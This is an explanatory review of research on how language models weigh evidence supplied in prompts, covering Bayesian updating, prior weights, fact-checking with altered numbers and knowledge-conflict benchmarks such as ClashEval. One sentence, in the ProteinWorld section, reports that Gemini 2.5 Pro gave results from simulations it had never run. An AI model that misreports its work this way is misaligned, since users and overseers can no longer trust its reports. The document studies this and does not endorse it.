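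The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on four of the datasets. The F1 score combines the share of true links that the model found with the share of its links that were true, and a perfect score is 1. Takayama and colleagues also used the car and weather datasets.

| Prompt and scoring | Family heights | Cars | Weather | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and data | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
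| Names only | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Data with nonsense names | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Reversed data, scored against the true links | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Reversed data, scored against the reversed links | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Hiding the names made the results much worse, while removing the data mostly made little difference. When the data were reversed, the model still reported the links that the names suggested. Adding the ecosystem data did raise the score, from 0.55 to 0.74, but the reversed data raised it further, to 0.83, so the model can't have been reading the causal direction from the numbers.

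This doesn't contradict the shifts that Takayama and colleagues measured. Cai and colleagues gave the models columns of raw data and no tools, so the models had to attempt the statistical analysis needed to find a causal direction themselves. When the models explained their steps, they tended to rely on correlations alone. Takayama and colleagues supplied the conclusion of an analysis, which is far easier to use. A current model with access to a programming tool could run the algorithm itself, so the 2024 result is best read as a record of what models could do at the time.

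### Wrong figures and missing comparisons

Fact-checking is a simpler test, because the model only has to compare two numbers. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) took real claims that fact-checkers had rated true and changed a number in each claim, leaving the evidence unchanged. A model that follows the number in the evidence should reject the altered claim.

GPT-5's verdicts mostly followed the number supplied. It rejected about 24% of the true claims before any change and 89% after the researchers replaced the figure with random digits. When they raised the figure by only 10% and wrote it out in words, GPT-5 rejected 86%, compared with 57% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Harmless changes had little effect on GPT-5, which accepted 76% of the claims before the researchers rounded the figures and 75% after. This is good evidence that a 2025 model's verdict can depend on the value of a number and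 not only on its presence.

Two changes had much less effect. GPT-5 rejected only 33% of claims in which a percentage had gained a minus sign, and 20% of those in which the researchers had hidden the digits behind "#" marks, which is no higher than the baseline. In their written reasoning, two other models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often treated the minus sign as a misplaced hyphen, and they filled in the hidden digits from the evidence, which suggests why GPT-5 rejected so few of these claims. The minus-sign result rests on 51 claims. It is also debatable whether a claim with a hidden number is false, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of a strange prompt.

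With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 88% of the minus-sign claims when the prompt included examples of altered claims, up from 59% without them. However, its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 72% to 63%. The examples seem to have made it more likely to reject numerical claims in general.

Aarnes and Setty changed the claims rather than the evidence, and recorded verdicts rather than probabilities. Noticing a mismatch is also much easier than deciding how much a number should count. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested the harder skill on clinical trials. In one of their prompts, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the model has to judge whether it follows that the drug accelerates healing. It doesn't, because there is no untreated group. The 40% healing rate would be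 encouraging if 20% of untreated wounds healed in that time, but discouraging if 60% did. Without the untreated rate, the result has no definite likelihood ratio.

Models often treated such numbers as proof that the treatment worked. When they didn't, the reason they gave was often that a 40% response rate seemed low, rather than that a comparison was missing. So they responded to the value of the number, but as if a response rate measured the strength of the evidence. But when the researchers asked directly whether the lack of a comparison group meant that the result proved nothing, five of the six models answered correctly at least 95% of the time.

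The average accuracy on the main task was 0.49, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.77. These figures are unreliable because they come from ten test items and the paper is inconsistent about the right answer. Its template labels the statements as contradicting the evidence, but its discussion treats "neutral" as correct. A model that sensibly answered that the evidence doesn't settle the question may have lost marks. The paper's examples of faulty reasoning are more informative than the scores.

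### Effect size, p-values and sample size

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test on recent models. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several versions of the open model Qwen3 a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug makes a particular gene more active in a line of cancer cells. They then revealed up to 16 results from related experiments and measured the model's verbalised probability at each number of results. In the drug experiments, each result consists of an effect size and a p-value, which is the probability of an effect at least that large if the drug does nothing. For these experiments, the researchers counted a hypothesis as true if the gene's activity had changed by more than 0.5 on a base-2 logarithmic scale (a rise of about 41%) with an adjusted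 p-value below 0.05.

On average, every model became more confident after a supporting result and less confident after a refuting one, and changed little after an inconclusive one. Recent models therefore distinguish, at least roughly, between numbers that support a claim and numbers that don't. But their confidence changed more than the outcomes justified, and they did not always give more weight to the more relevant experiments. In the drug data, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements that biologists consider more relevant.

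These averages can't show which statistic the models used. The effect size, the p-value and the relevance of the experiment all differ from one result to the next, so a model could get the right pattern from the effect size alone, or from checking whether the p-value is below 0.05. No published experiment seems to change only the p-value, only the effect size or only the sample size and then measure the shift in confidence.

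Sample size would be a particularly good test, because it can change the strength of the evidence enormously while the headline figure stays the same. Suppose that 50% of patients recover without treatment, and the claim is that a drug raises this to 60%. In a trial of 20 patients, 12 recover. In a trial of 200, 120 recover. Both trials report a recovery rate of 60%, but the likelihood ratios are

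$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{12}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{8} \approx 1.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{120}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{80} \approx 56$$

If the prior is 50%, the small trial should raise confidence to 60% and the large one to 98%. A model that responds only to the recovery rate would report the same confidence after both. A smaller p-value usually means stronger evidence, so a model that reads it correctly would become more confident, while a model that anchors on the number would become less confident.

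## Are the shifts as large as the evidence warrants?

GPT-4's confidence that age affects HbA1c fell much further than the algorithm's output seemed to justify, but judging the drop too large required guessing how often the algorithm misses real links. Researchers can avoid such guesses by generating the evidence from a process with known probabilities, such as coin flips. They can also ask the model how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then check whether its final probability follows from its own estimates.

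In some tests, the shifts are less than half as large as Bayes' rule requires, and in one they are three to six times too large. In others, models that reason before answering get the probability almost exactly right. The results differ partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because the studies measure different things. The formula below distinguishes these measures.

### The prior weight

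The formula comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. A typical item asks for 4 × 28 + 15, and the prompt adds that a calculator gave 137. The correct answer is 127. Call the supplied value *v* and the rival answer *y*, and write *q* for the model's probabilities before the evidence *e* and *p* for those after it. Bayes' rule for the two answers is then

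$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = \log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \log\frac{P(e \mid v)}{P(e \mid y)}$$

The last term depends only on the source. Suppose the calculator is right 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong values. If 137 is correct, it reports 137 with probability 0.99. If 127 is correct, it reports 137 with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is 9,900. If half of its errors on this sum are 137, the ratio falls to 0.99/0.005, or 198. Neither calculation includes the model's earlier confidence in 137, because the first term on the right already accounts for it.

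Kawada and Kellis allow for a model that counts its earlier opinion again. They split the shift into a multiple *a* of the earlier log-odds and a push from the evidence:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = \log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + a\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \text{push} = w\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \text{push}, \qquad w = 1 + a$$

Here *w* is the prior weight. A Bayesian has *a* = 0, so *w* = 1. When *w* is below 1, the prior affects the model's updated confidence less than it would under Bayes' rule.

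Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to its own answer and 0.05 to a rival, which gives prior odds of 18 to 1. If it gives those odds a weight of 1, as a Bayesian would, the evidence must favour the rival by 18 to 1 to make the two answers equally likely. With a weight of 0.4, the prior odds shrink to 18^0.4, or about 3.2 to 1, so evidence of that strength is enough. If the evidence favoured the rival by 10 to 1, a Bayesian would still prefer its original answer, but a model with a weight of 0.4 would prefer the rival by about 3 to 1.

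Discounting can also make a model less confident after it reads evidence that supports its answer. If the evidence favours that answer 2 to 1, a Bayesian goes from 18 to 1 up to 36 to 1, while the model with a weight of 0.4 drops to 6.4 to 1. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same effect for tools such as calculators and search engines. In its model of tool use, the final log-odds lie between the language model's own and those that the tool output supports, so weak support for a correct answer can lower the confidence of a language model that was already surer of it.

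In medicine, a low prior weight would mean neglecting the base rate. If 1 in 100 patients has a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, a patient who tests positive has an 8% probability of having the disease. A reader who gave the base rate a weight of 0.4 would arrive at 59%.

### What Kawada and Kellis measured

The researchers first recorded the probability that each model assigned to the correct value and to a series of wrong ones, with no evidence in the prompt. They then put each value in the prompt in turn and measured the token probabilities again. For a given sum and source, the evidence should add about the same amount to the final log-odds whichever value the prompt contains, so the slope of the final log-odds against the earlier log-odds gives the weight the model places on its prior.

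On arithmetic, the weight on a model's earlier log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine open models tested, with standard errors below 0.02. On word problems, logic puzzles and physics, it was between 0.13 and 0.69. In every model, the weight was lower when the value came from a tool than when a user stated it. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.44 with a tool and 0.85 with a user. For the small Gemma-4-E4B, it was 0.00 with a tool and 0.60 with a user, so the model's earlier log-odds had no effect on how it treated a tool's output.

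A model that follows Bayes' rule could still have a slope below 1 if it treats other sources as prone to the same mistakes it makes. If it gives 137 a fairly high probability, a source would also report 137 by mistake fairly often, so that report is weaker evidence than a report of an unlikely value such as 181. The push would then shrink as the earlier probability rose, which would bring the slope below 1. The difference between sources counts against this explanation, though. A person's mistakes probably resemble the model's more than a calculator's do, so the slope should have been lower for users than for calculators, but it was higher.

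The formula is also only approximate, because it assumes that the push acts on the supplied value alone, whereas in the experiments some of it also affected other answers. The push was very large, from 7 to 36 on the log scale. A calculator may well be reliable enough to justify a push of 7, which corresponds to about 1,100 to 1, but no source is reliable enough to justify a push of 36, which corresponds to more than a quadrillion to one.

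If a model discounts everything that came before each new message, its prior soon has little influence. After three messages at a weight of 0.4, the prior has a weight of 0.4³, or 0.064, and the 18 to 1 odds in the example have shrunk to 1.2 to 1. Kawada and Kellis tested two messages and found that the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. The shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first shift, while the formula predicted 47% to 91%. The later message also had more effect, although the order of two independent reports makes no difference under Bayes' rule. When the second message repeated the first word for word, it had little further effect, which is correct.

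### Three other exponents

Several other papers also summarise updating in a single number that would be 1 if the model followed Bayes' rule. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the prior weight because they multiply different quantities.

Imran and colleagues tested whether a model's shifts in confidence follow from its own likelihoods. Each case has two rival answers, a sentence of evidence and a short conversation before it. In separate runs, they measured the probability of each answer with and without the evidence, and the probability of the evidence given each answer. The log of the ratio between the last two probabilities is the expected shift in log-odds. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed shifts over 6,460 cases.

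The correlation between observed and expected shifts ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters, and larger models nearly always scored higher. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the shifts, so a model that always shifted a tenth as far as it should would still score 1. The slope of observed against expected shifts does measure size, and it was between 0.30 and 0.48. This slope scales only the evidence, and the prior keeps its full weight.

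The measured slopes suggest that the models shifted less than half as much as the evidence warranted. But noise in the likelihoods would flatten the slope, and there is probably a lot of it, because a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its content. If all the scatter came from this noise, the corrected slope for Qwen would be 0.48/0.74², or about 0.87. So Qwen probably did under-react, but perhaps only slightly. These were base models, with no training as chat assistants.

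Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, put coin flips into the prompt and measured the token probability of heads on the next flip. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads, and a sentence stating the coin's true bias had little effect on base models. Adding flips moved their predictions in the right direction. In one test, the coin came up heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The researchers fitted a discount factor that shrinks the starting prior and the count of all earlier flips each time a new flip arrives. The best fits were between 0.31 and 0.91.

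The paper describes this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, which seems generous. A discount of *γ* limits the model's memory to about 1/(1 − *γ*) flips, which is 11 flips at 0.91 and fewer than two at 0.31. But the coin did change halfway through, and anyone who suspected this would be right to discount old flips. The test can't distinguish a model with a short memory from one that detected the change.

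The remaining figure is above 1. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other models for probabilities over the possible answers to 4,975 reasoning problems, before and after giving them evidence such as a verifier's scores. They fitted

$$\log p = \alpha\,(\log q + \log b) + c$$

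where *b* is the strength of the evidence for each answer and *c* is a constant. The exponent *α* was 1.163 ± 0.084, and it multiplies the prior and the evidence together. In the drug-trial example, with a prior of 70% and a likelihood ratio of 4, it would turn the correct 90% into 93%.

| Study | Measured value | What it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Kawada and Kellis | 0.20 to 0.65 | The earlier log-odds |
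| Imran and colleagues | 0.30 to 0.48 | The evidence |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.31 to 0.91 | The prior and all earlier flips, again at each new flip |
| Farmer and colleagues | 1.163 | The prior and the evidence together |

The discount on coin flips is the measure most similar to the prior weight, and the two results agree in direction. The slope that Imran and colleagues report can't be used to check this, because their calculation subtracts the earlier log-odds in full, which assumes a prior weight of 1. If the real weight was lower, the difference would appear as unexplained scatter and reduce the coherence score.

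The exponent of 1.163 is also compatible with a low prior weight. A model that gave its prior a weight of 0.4 and the evidence a weight of 2 could produce much the same figure, because the formula applies one exponent to both. Farmer and colleagues tried a two-parameter version, but it predicted new data less well than the one-parameter version. That is strange if the second parameter was a separate weight for the evidence, because with about 130,000 observations an extra parameter should have barely worsened its predictions. The evidence strengths were also scores that the researchers had constructed, not true likelihoods, and rescaling these scores changed the exponent. So a value slightly above 1 isn't good evidence of over-reaction.

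### Tests with a known answer

When researchers build the process that generates the evidence, they can calculate the correct probability at every step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, did this for seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. (An unrelated benchmark with the same name, in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), tests how models estimate magnitudes and combine noisy cues.)

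In their coin task, a model sees up to 100 flips, one per turn, and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (1 + heads)/(2 + flips), so after six heads in eight flips it is 70%. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

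That overshoot may come from asking the model for a prediction rather than from a belief that the coin always lands heads. The researchers read the token probability of each option, so a model that picks the likelier side will put nearly all its probability there. GPT-4o did the same with the bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles.

In the second task, the model is given up to 50 of a user's film ratings and has to work out which of four types of viewer the user is, then predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues scored the models by total variation distance, which is how much probability would have to move for a model's answer to match the Bayesian one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

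| Distance from the Bayesian answer | Llama 3B | Llama 70B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of viewer | 61.4 | 45.4 | 61.3 | 47.3 |
| Rating of the new film | 28.1 | 53.0 | 36.7 | 65.7 |

Larger models were better at identifying the viewer but worse at predicting the rating. The models' answers were bound to differ somewhat from the Bayesian ones, because the prompt gave only the average ratings for each type of viewer, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. That can't explain why the gap in the rating task grew with model size. The larger models may have put almost all their probability on a single star rating, as they did with the coin.

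A third task, medical triage, has no exact Bayesian answer, but its cases are labelled by urgency. Even when the simulated patient described the symptoms accurately, the models classified 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases as "emergency". This could be caution rather than a mistaken belief, since sending a patient to hospital too early is usually a smaller error than sending one too late.

The largest over-reaction was in poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B what cards its opponent might hold, and compared 1,084 answers with a Bayesian calculation that took the opponent's bets into account. The model's shifts were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the strength of the evidence was only about 0.06. The model gave the weakest class of hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the Bayesian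 calculation.

Yet the model's answers stayed closer to the probabilities based on the cards alone than to those that included the bets. This is consistent with over-reaction, because large shifts in more or less random directions would bring the model no nearer to the right answer. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model makes shifts of nearly fixed size, whatever the evidence.

These failures come from older models or from models that answered without reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning. Its main test, ProteinWorld, describes eight invented classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret each result. The invented names prevent a model from using anything it learned in training.

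Without reasoning, every model did badly. Some recent ones identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end, the models' probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three open models from 2026 came very close to the exact answer however many results they received. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

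In a harder version of the problem, no formula gives the answer, so it has to be found by simulation. Without a way to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the Bayesian program.

So a recent model can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt contains all the numbers. Real evidence rarely comes with a likelihood ratio, and reasoning seems to help less without one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models that proposed experiments, saw the results and revised their beliefs, using a check that doesn't require known likelihoods. A Bayesian can't expect its own probability to rise or fall, because it should already have made any change it expects. Its squared changes in probability must therefore,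 on average, add up to the fall in its uncertainty, measured by *p*(1 − *p*). Going straight from 50% to 100% gives a squared change of 0.25, which equals the fall in uncertainty. Going from 50% to 90%, back to 10% and then to 100% gives squared changes that total 1.61 for the same fall.

The reasoning models changed their confidence more than the evidence warranted. Their later updates were better calibrated, which suggests that they discarded most of their prior belief after the first result. Igoe and colleagues similarly found that the confidence of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than the outcomes of biological experiments justified.

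### When breaking Bayes' rule gives better answers

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's final probabilities are from those given by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own prior and likelihoods. They call this the information processing gap. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, the models chose among four fixed hypotheses. Some ways of giving the model evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced updates that looked more like a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

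This doesn't refute Bayes' rule. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula that shows why. If *b* is the correct Bayesian probability and a model reports *r*, the Brier score it should expect is

$$b(1-b) + (r-b)^2$$

Any departure from *b* makes the score worse, but only if *b* comes from the true likelihoods. The information processing gap uses the model's likelihoods, which may be wrong. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes the same point about the older theory behind such measures, which goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner. The paper says they measure consistency with a given prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth.

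In the drug trial example, the prior is 50% and the true likelihood ratio is 4, so the correct posterior is 80%. Suppose a model assigns a positive trial a probability of 95% if the drug works and 5% if it doesn't. With the same prior, these probabilities imply a likelihood ratio of 19 and a posterior of 95%. If the model outputs 85% when asked directly for the posterior, its answers are incoherent, but the expected Brier score for 85% is only 0.0025 above the minimum, compared with 0.0225 for the coherent answer of 95%.

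Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in some way. One likely fault is that the models assign extreme likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) put questions from an earlier study of people to GPT-4o and Claude and collected priors, likelihoods and posteriors. In one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires complete certainty whatever the prior was. In another experiment, both the models and the people reported posteriors fairly close to those implied by their own numbers. Such agreement is easy when nearly every answer is close to 100%, so it reveals little about how a model handles moderate evidence.

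Another likely fault is treating related evidence as independent. If three news stories rely on the same poll, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts the poll three times. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes this problem in forecasts that a model revises as it searches for information. The researchers asked the model for the likelihoods of each search result, added the logarithms of the ratios and multiplied the total by a coefficient, which was 0.35 in one comparison. With that coefficient, three reports that each favour an outcome 4 to 1 together count as 4.3 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. The researchers imposed the coefficient to correct the model's likelihoods. It shrinks the evidence and leaves the prior unchanged, the reverse of what Kawada and Kellis observed.

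The prior can also be wrong, in which case giving it little weight might help. Gemma's raw confidence on the city-latitude questions was best calibrated when its log-odds were divided by 3.3, so a model this overconfident before seeing the evidence should give its prior log-odds a weight of about 0.30. In the arithmetic experiments, each model initially gave its most common wrong answer more probability than the truth on 77% to 96% of the problems used for that comparison. Giving that prior full weight would have made a correct report from a calculator harder to accept. Nobody seems to have tested whether models discount their priors more where those priors are less reliable, which is what would make the discount sensible.

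### Why some studies find too little movement and others too much

Giving the prior too little weight can by itself make shifts either too large or too small. They are too large when the evidence contradicts the model's prior and too small when it agrees, as in the example where the odds fell from 18:1 to 6.4:1. An average over many claims will therefore depend on how often the evidence contradicts the models' priors.

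A model that makes shifts of roughly fixed size, as Llama-3.1-70B seems to in poker, will over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. A single poker bet is usually weak evidence. The sentences that Imran and colleagues used often had extreme likelihood ratios, because a model can assign a long sentence a probability thousands of times higher after one answer than after another. Their slopes were also lowest for the least probable sentences, as we would expect if shifts had a roughly fixed size. This can't fully explain how newer models behave, since those that Igoe and colleagues tested at least changed their confidence less after inconclusive results than after clear ones.

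Differences between tasks don't fully explain why models shift too little or too much. In Samanta and colleagues' coin task, every model got the same flips and the same question, but the small models tended to shift too little and the large ones too much. Filbry and colleagues made the errors much smaller by switching on reasoning, without changing the task.

An experiment could settle this by giving one recent model a fixed set of claims, along with evidence for and against its initial answers at stated likelihood ratios of, say, 1.5, 4 and 50. Regressing the model's final log-odds on its initial log-odds and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio would give separate weights for the prior and the evidence. Repeating the test on the same claims with realistic evidence and no stated ratios would then show how much of the error comes from misjudging the evidence and how much from combining it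 badly with the prior.

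## When does supplied information override what the model already knows?

Most experiments on evidence in prompts record which answer the model gives but not how much its confidence changes. They take a question the model has answered from memory, add a document with a different answer and ask again. Researchers call this disagreement between memory and document a knowledge conflict. The document overrides the model's memory when it makes the new answer more likely than the original one. This takes only a small shift in confidence if the model was nearly undecided, but even a very large shift can leave the answer unchanged if the model was sure.

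### Stubborn models in 2021, receptive ones in 2023

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested versions of Google's T5 fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They swapped names in the passages to create conflicts with what the models already knew. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked a model who the US fought in the First World War, and it still answered Germany.

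The memorisation ratio is the share of answers that match the original rather than the substitute, excluding answers that match neither. In one version of T5, it was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that data, but only 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

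So these models mostly repeated answers from their fine-tuning. That training may also have taught them to ignore the passage, because the passages often lacked the answer. The ratio fell when Longpre and colleagues trained with passages that always contained the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained to read many passages at once rarely answered from memory, with ratios below 3.6% on one question set and 8.5% on another.

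Another weakness of name-swapping is that it leaves traces of the old answer, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. In their example, "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", the monument still points to Washington. They asked ChatGPT to write passages from scratch supporting a false or rival answer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often kept their own answers when given passages with swapped names. But on questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT kept its answer in only 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9% when given two of the passages written from scratch and no opposing evidence.

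The new passages differed from the name-swapped ones in more than coherence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of smooth writing. The passage that made Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France cited a government website and placed the royal palace there, so it contained several supporting claims, while a swapped name supplies one. Xie and colleagues also discarded passages that didn't clearly support their answer. The comparison shows that a passage without leftover clues can override memory, which is a narrower finding than the usual summary that coherent text overrides memory and incoherent text does not.

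They then supplied one passage for each answer. ChatGPT now kept its own answer in 43% of cases and GPT-4 in 65%, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. That label is questionable. If the two passages are equally strong, they cancel out, and Bayes' rule leaves the model with its prior, which favoured its own answer. It should then have kept that answer nearly every time, so 43% looks too low. (The label would fit better if the models had known that the supporting passage was their own earlier explanation, which adds no new information. Nothing in the prompt revealed this.)

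### ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often a document overrides a model's own answer as the difference between the two grows. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents, multiplying numbers by ten factors between 0.1 and 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

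The table gives results for cases in which either the model's first answer or the document was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer.

| Model | Own answer right: took the document's | Own answer right: kept it | Document right: took its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
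| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many wrong ones. Opus was therefore more selective, not just less likely to change its answers.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. Most questions had ten false versions of the document and one true one, whereas a retrieved document is usually right about a drug dose or a date. A reader who trusted these documents as much as documents normally deserve would make many of the same mistakes. The standard prompt also instructed the models to use the retrieved text. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but newer work has also found the two patterns below.

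### How sure the model was

Wu and colleagues used the token probabilities available from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 to compare how probable each model's first answer was with how often the model then took the document's answer. For each 10-point rise in the probability of the first answer, the models took the document's answer 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often. The drop was larger for dates than for news.

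That relationship is weak, since even the steepest slope implies a difference of only 45 points between a model with no confidence in its answer and one that is certain. This weak relationship is consistent with the low prior weights that Kawada and Kellis measured on arithmetic, although the two studies use different scales.

Accepting the supplied information so easily may not have been a mistake, because the models were very overconfident in their own answers. GPT-4o's prior probability averaged 85% on questions about names, but it answered only 45% of them correctly. Llama-3's prior probability averaged 73% across all the questions, but it answered only 23% correctly.

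Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern using a subject's popularity as a stand-in for the model's confidence. When they gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its own answer and one supporting a conflicting answer, it kept its own in about 80% of cases on questions about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with roughly 65% overall.

### How plausible the supplied value was

Models were also less likely to adopt a document's value the more that value had been altered. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation in adults. The medical reference gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o incorrectly answered 20 mg when it had no document.

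| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the absurd values and accepted the correct one, but it also accepted a dose 50% above the true limit. The model accepts moderate errors, which human readers are also least likely to notice.

Distance alone can't explain the pattern. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg, which is 2.25 times its own figure, and rejected 12 mg, which is within a factor of 1.7. What matters under Bayes' rule is how probable the model found each value beforehand. Suppose GPT-4o gave 20 mg a probability of 60%, 45 mg 2%, 12 mg 0.3% and 300 mg one in a million, and suppose a document multiplies the odds of its value against any other by 100. The odds of 45 mg against 20 mg then go from 1:30 to 3.3:1, and the document wins. The odds of 12 mg reach only 1:2, and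 those of 300 mg about 1:6,000. (These probabilities are invented, but a model with roughly these beliefs would give exactly the answers in the table.)

The prior odds between the model's answer and the document's therefore depend on both how strongly the model holds its own answer and how plausible the document's answer is. Distance from the reference value is a rough measure of that plausibility, and sometimes a bad one. One ClashEval item gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a document that multiplied the time by ten, to just over eight minutes. ClashEval counts this as following an extreme error, but eight minutes is far more believable than the reference time.

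### Answers the model already half believes

Kawada and Kellis tested whether a wrong answer's plausibility matters separately from its distance from the correct answer. For each arithmetic problem, they sampled the model repeatedly to find its most common wrong answer. They then supplied either that answer or other wrong values that were equally far from the correct answer and had the same relation to its last digit. If only distance mattered, the model would accept both kinds equally often.

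All nine models accepted their own typical errors more often than the matched values, though the difference was small in some that accepted nearly everything. Gemma-4-31B accepted its typical error 65.4% of the time and the matched values 6.4% of the time. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their typical errors on 99% of trials and the matched values on 63% to 66%.

A perfect Bayesian would also be easier to persuade of something it half believed. The danger comes from sources whose errors resemble the model's own, and a source's accuracy rating doesn't show whether they do. Suppose two calculators each give a wrong result on 5% of sums. Gemma-4-31B would adopt a wrong result on about 0.3% of sums with a calculator whose errors are like the matched values, but on about 3.3% with one that makes Gemma's typical errors.

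Information from another language model may contain the same mistakes the model would make itself, unlike the output of a real calculator. This is clearest when the source is a second copy of the same model, because its most common wrong answer is also the one the first copy is most likely to accept. Prompts seldom include the information a model would need to discount such a source.

### Whether the model has just given its own answer

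Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies seemed to disagree because they put models in three different situations, each with a different factor deciding whether supplied information overrides what the model knows. The tests used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most questions were about films, books and other creative works, and the evidence was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director.

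| Situation | Prompt | Proposed deciding factor | Rate of following the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source updating | The false sentence, then the question | Quality of the text | 85% to 99% |
| Competitive integration | The model's own answer in an earlier turn, then the false sentence | How well the model knows the fact | 53% to 96% |
| Task-appropriate selection | An instruction to use only the document, or only the model's own knowledge | The instruction | Nearly 100%, or 6% to 71% |

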